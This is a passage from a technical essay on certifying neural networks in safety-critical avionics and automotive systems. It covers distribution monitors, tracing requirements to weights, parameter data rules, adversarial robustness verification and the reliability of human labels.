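The researchers also damaged the images artificially. The distribution monitor rejected every image with heavy noise. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those errors. In medium fog, the monitor rejected 58.7% of all images even though the network had handled them correctly.

Improving the detectors may not be enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty or on how far its internal features lie from those of the training data. Neither quantity measures whether an input is unfamiliar. A half-hidden pedestrian can make the network uncertain on an ordinary road, and a strange object can produce features similar to those of the training data. These errors persist with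 larger models and more data.

When a detector misses an input from outside the domain, the verification claim no longer applies, yet the system uses the output as though it did. The risk for each image has two parts:

P(wrong, accepted) = P(inside, wrong, accepted) + P(outside, wrong, accepted)

Testing inside the domain can limit only the errors that occur there. Suppose one image in 1,000 comes from outside the domain, the detector misses 10% of those, and the network is wrong on half of the missed ones. The error rate from outside images is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005, or one image in 20,000, however well the network performs inside the domain. A developer who relies on the detector therefore needs evidence of its miss rate, which means collecting examples of conditions that the ODD may not mention. The estimate can also go out of date. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance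 of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a new road layout.

### The FAA's definition of intended behaviour

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has told industry that a model's output is intended behaviour for inputs inside its operational design domain (ODD) and unintended behaviour for inputs outside it. To define the intended behaviour, the FAA also wants data covering all valid input values. For a network such as VerticalCAS, where a program can check exactly whether an input is inside the ODD, anyone can tell intended from unintended behaviour without knowing the correct outputs.

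The definition is poorly suited to wrong outputs inside the domain, because it classes them as intended behaviour. In the runway test, 15.6% of images passed the check on the approach cone and still produced an error. By the FAA's wording, all of those errors are intended, while the correct results on the 15.9% of images that failed the check are unintended. The FAA does address errors inside the domain by also expecting applicants to set requirements on the model's precision and expected error. But a missed runway then adds to an error rate, whereas in conventional software a wrong output for a valid input breaches a requirement and somebody has to correct it. The forgotten maintenance branch in the horn's code, which could mute the warning at a valid altitude, would also count as intended behaviour under the FAA's definition.

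## Tracing requirements to weights, and where the weights belong in the paperwork

In conventional software, traceability would expose the forgotten maintenance branch even without a test, because a reviewer reading the horn's code would find no requirement for that branch. Engineers can also follow the links from a requirement to its code to see what a change will affect. If the customer wants the horn to sound below 600 feet instead of 500, the links lead to one comparison in the code and to the tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet, and the rest of the software can stay as it is.

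A link can be as simple as a comment above a function that gives the requirement's number. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that writing such a comment makes somebody think of a justification, even though the comment is not a formal one. According to Studzinski Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, the links must reach the executable program at design assurance level A and the source code at Levels B and C, while at Level D verification by tests is enough.

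### Why the links fail for weights

Suppose the six-weight network, after its one training step, is required to warn when the aircraft is low and descending fast. No single weight implements this requirement. For example, the output weight of 0.6 multiplies the first neuron's value whenever that neuron is active, whether or not a warning is due. The value −0.975 also can't be traced back to any requirement, since it came from the training step. If the customer wants an earlier warning, the developer changes the examples and trains again. One step on one example changed three of the six weights, and a full training run normally changes all of them, so the developer cannot assume that any earlier test result still holds.

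A more realistic case is a network that researchers trained for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It has five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one for each piece of advice the system can give. With one weight per connection and one bias per neuron, the number of parameters is

(5 × 50 + 50) + 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) + (50 × 5 + 5) = 13,305.

All of a network's parameters except the 255 in the last layer can affect all five outputs. The full set has 45 such networks, with 598,725 parameters in total.

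Dmitriev and colleagues call this the traceability issue and conclude that a trained model cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives. In 2023 slides, the avionics company Collins Aerospace calls the objectives irrelevant because neither the weights nor the lines of inference code represent design choices traceable to specific requirements. A list linking each of 13,305 numbers to every requirement would be worthless, but the objectives exist partly to catch functions that nobody asked for, and Collins lists how to show that training has introduced none as an open challenge. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's 2024 roadmap will still require applicants to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable to requirements.

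### Tracing the data and the engineers' decisions

Aravantinos and Diehl argued that engineers use neural networks for functions that nobody has managed to break down into low-level requirements. For tracing, they replaced those requirements with everything a training framework needs to produce the network: the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, the random seeds and the software versions.

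Linking the data to requirements is hard. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban context, every image in the set is urban, so linking them all to that requirement doesn't justify including any particular image. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides "urban" into entries such as roundabouts and one-way streets. An entry linked to too many images is too broad to be useful, and one linked to very few is probably too narrow.

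In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) built links of this kind for a network that reads airport signs. They tagged each image with the data requirements it helps meet, such as the airport, weather, time of day and distance, and a tool assembled the tags into a table. The four time-of-day tags cover 552 images, but the four weather tags (fair, rain, snow and fog) cover only 480, so at least 72 images have no weather tag. A reviewer can find a gap like this in minutes, but no comparable check exists for weights.

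Engineers find the architecture and the learning configuration by trial and error, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose linking each version of the network to the previous one, with a score showing the improvement. They admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming to have got it right the first time. The safety conference SAFECOMP rejected their paper in 2019, and they published the anonymous reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements.

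Later proposals call for more thorough records but are open to the same objection. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists what determines a network's output: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the inference code and the input. It proposes tools that track versions of the data, code and models. EASA similarly expects developers to document the whole process from raw data to deployed model, so that auditors can find the cause of an anomaly. In AIDGE, a French software platform described by Studzinski Perotto and colleagues, each layer is meant to keep the same label from the trained model to the generated source code. This links the model to its code, which is easier than linking requirements to weights.

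With such records, an engineer whose network misreads a sign in fog can find the 96 foggy training images and check their labels. The records don't show which weights caused the error. If the engineer adds more foggy images and retrains, the network may also behave differently in sunshine, and the links don't show which tests can be skipped.

### Circuits as trace links

In 2018 Aravantinos and Diehl wrote that interpreting the role of one particular neuron was generally acknowledged to be impossible. Researchers have since traced some behaviours to circuits, which are small groups of connected internal elements. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how one of Anthropic's models names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas, and when they replaced these with features representing California,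 the model answered Sacramento. This is better evidence than a comment in source code, because an experiment confirmed the link between the features and the answer.

The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even the successful explanations captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The circuits also belong to a more readable substitute model that approximates the original, so linking a requirement to a feature does not yet link it to particular weights in the original model.

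Another approach is to train a network that is easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a language model's weights to zero and isolated small, readable circuits for simple tasks. They found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. An ACAS Xu network is far below that size, so the technique may suit small avionics networks better than large vision models. It would mostly help a developer find the part that implements a requirement. To show that the network contains nothing else, the developer would also have to account for every remaining weight.

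### Source code, requirements or data

DO-178C sets different objectives for different kinds of item, so an applicant has to decide what kind the weights are. There are three candidates:

| Weights classed as | Main demands on them | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Comply with low-level requirements and trace to them | A to C |
| Low-level requirements | Comply with high-level requirements and trace to them; tests cover them | A to C |
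| Parameter data item | Every element has the correct value | A to D |
| | Verification covers every element | A to C |

If the weights are source code, somebody has to write low-level requirements from which a programmer could produce 13,305 numbers. Aravantinos and Diehl's package of data, architecture and configuration comes closest to such requirements, but a training framework rather than a programmer turns it into weights. They compare the framework to a code generator, whose output also needs justifying, and add that people can at least read ordinary generated code.

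Dmitriev and colleagues classify the trained model as the low-level requirements. System engineers train the network and give it to the software team as a design model, a category that DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, already includes. The network's arithmetic is simple enough for programmers to write the code directly from the model. Requirements in ordinary language sit above the model and take the place of high-level requirements.

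In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried this on an earlier version of the sign reader. The system had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away with at least 95% precision. They derived the network's requirements from this and other system requirements. The network had to find signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in a 128-by-128-pixel image within 100 milliseconds. Testers can check all of these requirements without knowing what any weight does.

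This is sufficient at Level D, where the objectives for low-level requirements don't apply. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a Level D network can meet every applicable objective with existing methods. Their conclusion is sound, but it depends on how little Level D requires, and the network is no more traceable than before. The FAA has also started at Level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it agreed with Collins on a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots.

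From Level C upwards, the developer has to verify the low-level requirements. For the 2023 version of the sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 additional objectives. They met 14 directly, in several cases by testing the model when a reviewer would normally read the requirements, and covered four more by testing the model instead of the final code. The remaining five included tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones and reporting derived requirements to the safety assessors. The horn had one derived requirement, the count of three readings. Training may build many comparable decisions into a network, and the developer cannot list them.

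For these objectives they relied mainly on the system's architecture. Two networks of different designs look for the sign, and a monitor blocks the result unless they agree. Different people built the networks in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. To agree, the networks must identify the same type of sign and their boxes must overlap enough, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered. The developers set the minimum overlap at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They argue that each network then needs to meet only Level D.

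This argument makes the missing trace links less important, but it doesn't supply them. It depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake. A threshold based on how often they agree is not evidence of that, because both can agree on a wrong answer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. The case for Level D would therefore rest entirely on evidence that the networks fail independently.

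### The rules for parameter data

A parameter data item (PDI) is data that changes what software does without changing its executable code, and that the developer manages separately. Weights appear to fit this definition well. Zhong, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *DO-178C-based parameter data item airworthiness certification strategy* that the definition includes data that is used only in calculations and never changes the path a program takes.

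The files that engineers usually treat this way are easier to check. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) gives the example of a Level A engine controller with a lookup map that corrects its pressure sensor for temperature. The software requirements fix the size of the map and the permitted range of values, and the factory fills in the values for each unit. Each entry has its own meaning, so a technician can compare it with a measurement. Zhong and colleagues at a Chinese certification centre describe a Level D flight recorder whose parameter file allocates memory to each type of recorded data. The developers had a test case for every element of the file.

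DO-178C has two objectives for the contents of such files, numbered A-5 #8 and A-5 #9. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, a joint user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains the difference in another paper, *Objectives #8, 9 Differences* (2022). The forum's papers are explanatory and not binding. Objective #8 requires the file to match the structure defined in the high-level requirements and to contain nothing else. Each element must also have the correct value, be consistent with the other elements and comply with its stated attributes, such as its range. Objective #9 requires evidence that verification covered every element. The forum likens it to structural coverage and suggests, as one possible method, a record linking each element to its test cases, procedures and results.

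For an ACAS Xu network, the structural part of #8 is straightforward. The requirements can specify 13,305 numbers in arrays of stated sizes, each within a stated range, and a program can check the file. It is much harder to say what "correct value" means for a single weight.

It could mean the value that training produced. This fits the planned aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States). *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) describes the standard's main aim for implementation as preserving the meaning of the trained model on the final hardware. A computer can compare 13,305 stored numbers with the originals in a fraction of a second. But a network trained on wrongly labelled data would pass, because the comparison detects only copying errors.

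If "correct" means the value that the required behaviour calls for, no such value exists for one weight taken alone. In the six-weight network after training, the first neuron's incoming weights are 1.075 and −0.975, and its output weight is 0.6. Doubling the first two and halving the third gives 2.15, −1.95 and 0.3, and the network's output stays the same for every input, because

0.3 × ReLU(2.15·s − 1.95·a) = 0.6 × ReLU(1.075·s − 0.975·a).

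Either 0.6 or 0.3 can therefore be correct, depending on the other weights. Neurons in the same layer can also swap places, along with their connections, without changing the function. These swaps alone give an ACAS Xu network more than 10³⁸⁶ arrangements of the weights that compute the same outputs. Only the whole set of weights can be correct or incorrect, and the developer has to judge it by testing the network's behavior.

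Objective #9 is easy to satisfy on a literal reading. Every input passes through every multiplication, so a single test uses every weight. The record the forum suggested would have 13,305 rows with the same entry for one network, and 598,725 rows for all 45 networks.

A stricter reading would count a weight as covered only when it affects the output. In the trained six-weight network, the descent from 500 feet at 1,500 feet per minute activates the first neuron and covers three weights. A descent from the same height at 300 feet per minute activates the second neuron and covers the other three. The outputs are 0.675 and 0.56, so with the threshold at 0.6 the horn sounds only in the first case. Both results match the labels, so the tests pass with every weight covered. But for an aircraft in level flight at 10,000 feet, the output is 16, and the horn sounds when it should not.

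### The dispute over treating weights as parameter data

Dmitriev and colleagues reject this classification. They cite section 6.6 of DO-178C, which would require the developer to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. They consider this practical for a small, simple set of parameters but impossible for a large network that nobody can interpret. The classification also has a drawback at Level D, where objective #8 applies but the objectives for low-level requirements do not.

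According to the forum's 2020 paper, if a tool fills the parameter file and nobody verifies the result against objectives #8 and #9, the developer should qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it can be trusted for that use. A developer might therefore try to qualify the training software, but this would show only that it carried out the calculation correctly. Training software can work perfectly and still produce a poor network, because its job is to reduce the loss on the examples it receives. The developer would still need evidence that the resulting weights meet the high-level requirements.

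Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, treat their neural network's weights as parameter data. They want to be able to retrain the network without changing the documents for the code. The network estimates a helicopter's weight at takeoff from 14 flight parameters, and they assume Level C. Its average error on 2,110 test samples was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, against a limit of 3%.

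They apply three checks to the weights and their implementation:

- A checksum confirms that the stored file is intact before the network runs.
- A limit on the overall size of the weights, set by their size before training, helps keep intermediate results within the range the computer can handle.
- The network on the aircraft computer must give exactly the same output as the trained model. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format did so. The ninth used an instruction that combines multiplication and addition and rounds differently.

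These are good defences against corrupted files, numerical overflow and faulty implementation, but they don't establish that any weight has the right value to produce the required behaviour. A file full of zeros would satisfy the size limit and could have a valid checksum, and a faithful implementation would reproduce the network's useless outputs. The accuracy test would expose the problem, but that test measures the combined effect of all the weights.

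Valot and colleagues take two conditions for parameter data from DO-178C: the code must be robust to the file's structure and attributes, and the project's records must allow the file to be managed separately. They do not include verification of all the resulting behaviour, the condition that led Dmitriev and colleagues to reject the approach. A regulator might also question whether the weights are separate, because the build process links them into the final program. Zhong and colleagues hold that a parameter file sharing a part number with the executable is part of the software and falls under the ordinary software objectives.

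Even if a regulator accepts the classification, it saves less work on retraining than it seems to. The forum's 2020 paper states that any change to a parameter file completed before certification requires an impact analysis, new verification and recertification. For a table of sensor corrections, the analysis may show that a change affects only one sensor over a narrow range of temperatures. After retraining a network, the developer has to assume that any of its outputs may have changed.

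## Choosing test inputs when the input space is enormous

Retesting conventional software after a change is practical because testers can use a few inputs to represent all the others. Under DO-178C, testers should divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes and test values from each class, including boundary values. *Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020) quotes the standard's definition, under which a test of one representative value is "equivalent to a test of other values of the class".

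When the gear is up and the altitude is valid, the horn requirement divides altitude readings into two classes. Readings below 500 feet must count towards a warning, and readings of 500 feet or more must not. A test at 300 feet stands for 200 and 400 because the code does the same thing with all three. Tests at 499 and 500 feet check that the program divides the readings where the requirement does. If the programmer had typed 50 instead of 500, a test at 30 feet would still pass, but the one at 499 would fail. If the programmer had typed "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", only the test at 500 would fail.

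Cantone, a US Navy safety engineer, proposes treating two inputs as equivalent if they follow the same path through the program's code. Each input follows one path, so it belongs to exactly one class. The rule isn't perfect even for ordinary code, since a path that divides by the altitude minus 137 fails only when the altitude is 137. But it works for the horn, where the path determines the output.

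A network's inference code has no branches that depend on the image, so Cantone's rule puts all images into one class and a single test would be enough. A finer rule treats each neuron as a branch. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) compare a program's paths to a network's activation patterns, which record which neurons are active and which give zero. An ACAS Xu network has 300 of these neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, although many can never occur. Sun and colleagues consider covering every pattern intractable for a network of practical size, and testers have proposed weaker measures, such as requiring each neuron to be active in at least one test.

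Two inputs with the same activation pattern can get different answers. In the trained six-weight network, descents from 500 feet at 200 and 300 feet per minute both activate only the second neuron. Their outputs are 0.64 and 0.56, and the threshold is 0.6, so the horn sounds for the slower descent but not the faster one. At 500 feet, the horn sounds below 250 feet per minute, is silent from there to about 1,384, and sounds again above that. Nobody specified the boundary at 250, and the two labelled examples, at 300 and 1,500, would not reveal it. An engineer can find it by drawing a graph because the network has only two input variables.

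### Too many images to sort into classes

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, each from 0 to 255. That allows 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ images, or about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷. Most are speckle that no camera would produce, but the rest are still far too many to list. Changing each value of a single photograph by at most 1 gives about 10⁷¹⁸²⁰ versions that look the same to a person. By comparison, if the altimeter reports whole feet from 0 to 2,500, the horn's three conditions have 10,004 possible combinations of inputs, and a computer could test them all almost instantly.

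Testers therefore group images by what they show, such as a pedestrian at dusk, or by combinations of operating conditions. These groups help organise a test set, but they come from human descriptions, and training does nothing to make the network treat all images in a group alike.

Grouping images by similarity doesn't produce classes either. In Cantone's numerical example, 3 is within 2 of 5 and 5 is within 2 of 7, but 3 is not within 2 of 7, so closeness cannot divide a set into separate classes. Similarly, a series of images can go from a clearly visible pedestrian to solid fog in steps too small to notice, yet the correct answer has to change somewhere along the way.

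### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that is very close to another input but gets a different label. The usual way to find one is to calculate how each pixel value affects the loss, using the same arithmetic that training uses for the weights, and then shift every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the loss.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a neuron adds up 150,528 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, with weights of size 0.01. Moving every value by one brightness step, 1/255, in whichever direction increases the sum raises it by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically change the sum by about 0.015. Tests with ordinary camera noise are therefore unlikely to reveal the failures that an attacker could find.

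*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on three traffic-sign networks, two of which recognise over 95% of German signs. For each network, the test uses three images and five limits on how far any pixel value may change, from 1 to 15. In 36 of the 45 cases, the winning tool found an altered image that changed the network's answer. No tool proved the answer stable in any of the other nine. These networks use weights of +1 and −1 almost throughout to save memory, so other networks may do better.

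Natural conditions would rarely produce such a precise pattern of changes. But to define an equivalence class is to claim that the system handles every member the same way, and any description a tester is likely to write would put both images of each pair in the same class.

### Proving that nearby inputs get the same answer

Instead of assuming that an input's neighbours get the same answer, an engineer can try to prove it. A network *f* is locally robust at an input *x*, for a distance ε, if

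class of f(x′) = class of f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is usually the largest change to any single input value, so ε = 2/255 lets every pixel value move by up to two steps. Other measures count the changed values or use Euclidean distance. Like the invariants in a partial specification, robustness does not imply correctness.

**Bound propagation** calculates the range of values that each neuron can take across the whole region. In the trained six-weight network, the output at 500 feet and 1,500 feet per minute is 0.675. Let each input vary by 0.05, so that the altitude runs from 450 to 550 feet and the descent rate from 1,450 to 1,550. The first neuron is then at least

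1.075 × 1.45 − 0.975 × 0.55 = 1.0225.

The second neuron stays at zero, so the output is at least 0.6 × 1.0225 = 0.6135. This one calculation proves that the horn sounds for every input in the region.

Bound propagation can also fail to prove that a network is robust when it is. At 800 feet and 1,200 feet per minute, the output is 0.626. If each input varies by 0.02, the method gives a lower bound of 0.553, which is below the threshold, but the lowest output the network can produce there is 0.603. The calculation assumed a descent rate of 1,180 in one neuron and 1,220 in the other, which cannot both be true. Better tools avoid this error by carrying formulas from layer to layer instead of ranges. But when a neuron is active for only part of the region, these tools have to enclose its bent graph between straight lines, and the resulting slack accumulates through the layers. The method is fast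 enough for large networks, but a bound that is too loose cannot show whether the network is robust.

**Complete solvers** run until they find a proof or a counterexample. A common method, branch and bound, picks a neuron that might be active or zero, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each. With 40 such neurons, there could be 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion. Good bounds usually eliminate most of them early, but the solver isn't guaranteed to finish in a useful time.

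**Randomised smoothing** replaces the original classifier with a new one. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability *p* above one half, the new classifier gives the same answer within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

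where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, R is about 0.58. That would allow a large change to one pixel value, but if the change is spread evenly over 150,528 values, each can move by less than half a brightness step.

Smoothing works with any network because it doesn't use the network's internals. But the guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it is statistical because the program estimates *p* from samples. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, the program needs 688 noisy copies of an image that all get the same label. At ten images per second, the rate required of the SMIRK pedestrian brake, that is 6,880 network runs per second. Doubling R with the same noise would take about four million copies per image.

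### The 2026 verification competition

In 2018, Sun and colleagues described solvers based on constraints as limited to networks with hundreds of neurons. VNN-COMP, which has compared verification tools every year since 2020, shows how far they have come. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. These are some of its results:

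| Network | Parameters | Input values | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Limits on the advice over ranges of inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Robustness, expected trends and output ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
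| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Robustness, from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty depends heavily on the architecture, the training and the size of the permitted change, not only on the size of the network. The largest network in the table has no unsolved problems, while transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters have 77.

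The percentages also don't measure how robust typical networks are, because the people who proposed the problems selected them to challenge the tools. For the transformers, they removed images that a simple method could verify and images for which an attack succeeded. One test without this selection used six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 test images each. The first two rows below are for CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels square, and the third is for TinyImageNet:

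| Permitted change | Correct on the original image | Correct and proved robust | Unresolved after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 (wider network) | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, those attempts alone used about 35 days of computing.

A developer also needs evidence that the verification tool gives correct answers. Ladner and colleagues list eight of the 13 tools as giving at least one incorrect answer or failing to supply a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but those problems are poor at exposing false proofs, and ACT made ten such errors on other problems. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no such errors. Its developers built it in two months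 with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and rounding can change the answer close to a decision boundary. A developer would therefore have to show that the proof still holds on the aircraft's computer, which may round differently, as one of Valot and colleagues' configurations did.

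### Beyond the neighbourhood of a test image

A proof of local robustness covers the region around one image. A photograph taken a tenth of a second later from a moving car will differ from that image by more than two brightness steps in many places, so the proof does not apply to it. The 60.3% in the table can be used to estimate how often the network would be both correct and robust on new images of the same kind, but this statistical estimate depends on the choice of test images, just as an ordinary accuracy score does.

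Proving robustness around more images cannot close the gap completely, because no useful classifier is robust everywhere. If a network were robust at every image in the series that fades from a pedestrian to fog, and each step were smaller than ε, it would give the first and last images the same label. The requirement must therefore allow the label to change somewhere, and engineers would need a definition of a visible pedestrian to specify where.

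When a network has few inputs, a solver can cover the whole domain. In one set of competition problems, entrants had to determine whether safety checks for control systems with two to six variables were valid throughout a bounded range of states. The winner settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

For cameras, a further problem is that ε measures changes in pixel values, which correspond poorly to changes in the world. Suppose thin fog replaces a tenth of the light at each pixel with pale grey of brightness 200. A dark pixel of brightness 20 becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38, a change of 18 steps. That is more than twice the largest change in the table above, yet a person would still recognise the scene easily. Raising ε to 18/255 would include the fog, but it would also include every pattern in which the pixels change independently by up to 18 steps. A network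 might fail on one of those patterns and still work well in fog.

A change of viewpoint is harder still. When a camera moves sideways by the width of one pixel, pixel values along the edge between a black coat and a white wall can change by almost their full range. MetaRoom, another set of competition problems, uses pixel ranges calculated from small camera movements in a three-dimensional model of a room. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 60 kilometres per hour covers in less than a millionth of a second.

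Engineers can avoid pixel limits by placing a model of the disturbance in front of the network and letting the solver vary the model's few settings. In one example from the competition, a generative network slants handwritten digits before a classifier labels them. α,β-CROWN solved all 72 problems in that example, 64 of them with proofs. The same approach could work for fog, but the proof would cover only the fog the model can produce, so someone would have to show that the model matches real fog closely enough.

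### Whether boundary-value analysis still applies

Salay and colleagues list boundary-value analysis among the ISO 26262 techniques that engineers can apply unmodified to a learned component. They reason that it is a black-box technique, using only inputs and outputs, so how the component was built does not matter. This is true of running the tests. If SMIRK has to recognise pedestrians within 80 metres, a tester can place one at 79, 80 and 81 metres without knowing anything about the network.

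The reason for choosing those distances is weaker for a neural network. In conventional software, 80 would probably appear in a comparison, where a programmer could have typed the wrong number or sign. A network contains no such comparison, so an error at 80 metres is not obviously more likely than one at 63. Testing there is still somewhat useful because training images may be scarce near the limits of the domain, as they were for runways filling a large part of the picture. But passing at 79 and 80 metres is poor evidence for the distances in between.

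Applying the technique to the network's actual inputs is less useful. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project for car software, advises testers to vary one input at a time around its limits while keeping the others at normal values, and then to try combinations. For a 224-by-224 color image, setting each value in turn to 0 and to 255 would take 301,056 tests, and each would show the same scene with one altered pixel.

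The boundaries most worth testing are the network's own, such as the one at 250 feet per minute in the six-weight example. Attacks and solvers can find points near them, but methods that use the weights are no longer black-box. Someone who knows the correct answer must also judge whether the boundary is in the right place. An expert can give that answer at once for level flight at 500 feet, but two experts may disagree about a half-visible figure in fog.

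## Knowing the right answer for each test

A test is useful only if the tester has a way to know what the output should have been. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. For conventional software, the oracle comes from the requirement. If the gear is up and three valid readings in a row are 499 feet, the horn must sound, and the tester can write that down before running the program. DO-178C assumes that testers can specify the right output in advance. Its definition of a test case, quoted in the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), includes "test inputs, execution conditions, and expected results".

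The requirements for a pedestrian detector never define "pedestrian", so the expected result for each image has to come from somewhere else, usually a person who labels the image, a second sensor, or the simulator that generated it. Engineers often call these answers "ground truth", and Agogino and colleagues describe labelled data as correct examples of the function to be learned. Barr and colleagues use "ground truth" for an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, and say that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. A real oracle can accept a wrong output or reject a right one.

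### Human labels

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image collections. Annotators marked every possible object over three rounds, others drew boxes around the marks, and at least 11 people then chose a class for each box. Experts checked samples of the old and new labels:

| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels | Wrong class in original labels |
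|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (driving) | 41.5% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% | 1.4% |

The KITTI figure is high partly because it counts objects in regions that the dataset's creators had marked "don't care". Many of the missing objects are also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators agreed on, the omissions came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 7.3% in COCO. An earlier study of KITTI alone, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate.

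Adding annotators reduces errors less than it would if they made mistakes independently. If each of 11 annotators independently chose the wrong class 10% of the time, a majority would be wrong on about 0.03% of objects. In the new labels, however, the experts judged 3.0% to 4.4% of classes wrong, slightly more than in the originals, although the difference was within the margin of error. The experts may have been stricter than the crowd, but annotators who look at the same blurred shape also tend to make the same mistake. The wording of the task can bias them towards the same answer. When it included a proposed class for kitchen objects in COCO, the share of annotators choosing that class rose by 16.8 percentage points, but there was no such effect in KITTI.

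People don't agree on the right answer for some objects. In the pedestrian study, with 11 answers per box to "Is the object a pedestrian?", the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who would say yes was 0.41 wide on average. The researchers split the question in two, asking whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and collected more answers where people disagreed. With about 48 answers per box, the interval narrowed to 0.24. Drawing and checking each box took almost four minutes of annotators' time. The result is a share, such as 70% "pedestrian", and someone still has to decide whether the car must brake for the object.

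Commercial projects also have trouble labeling data correctly. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identifies 18 recurring types of error in a study of six companies and four research institutes. Some came from ambiguous instructions, and others from annotators who did not know what the labels were for.

### When labels are wrong more often than the network may be

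Suppose a detector may give a wrong yes-or-no answer on 0.01% of images, and a tester has 10,000 labelled images. (That is too few to establish such a low rate, even with perfect labels.) The limit allows one failure, but if 1% of the labels are wrong, the test set contains about 100 wrong labels.

Let *e* be the network's error rate and *q* the labels' error rate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of images on which the network and the label disagree is

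e(1 − q) + q(1 − e).

When *q* is 1%, a perfect network disagrees with about 100 labels, a network exactly at the limit with about 101, and a network ten times worse than the limit with about 110. The number of wrong labels varies by about 10 between samples, so the tester cannot tell these networks apart by counting disagreements.

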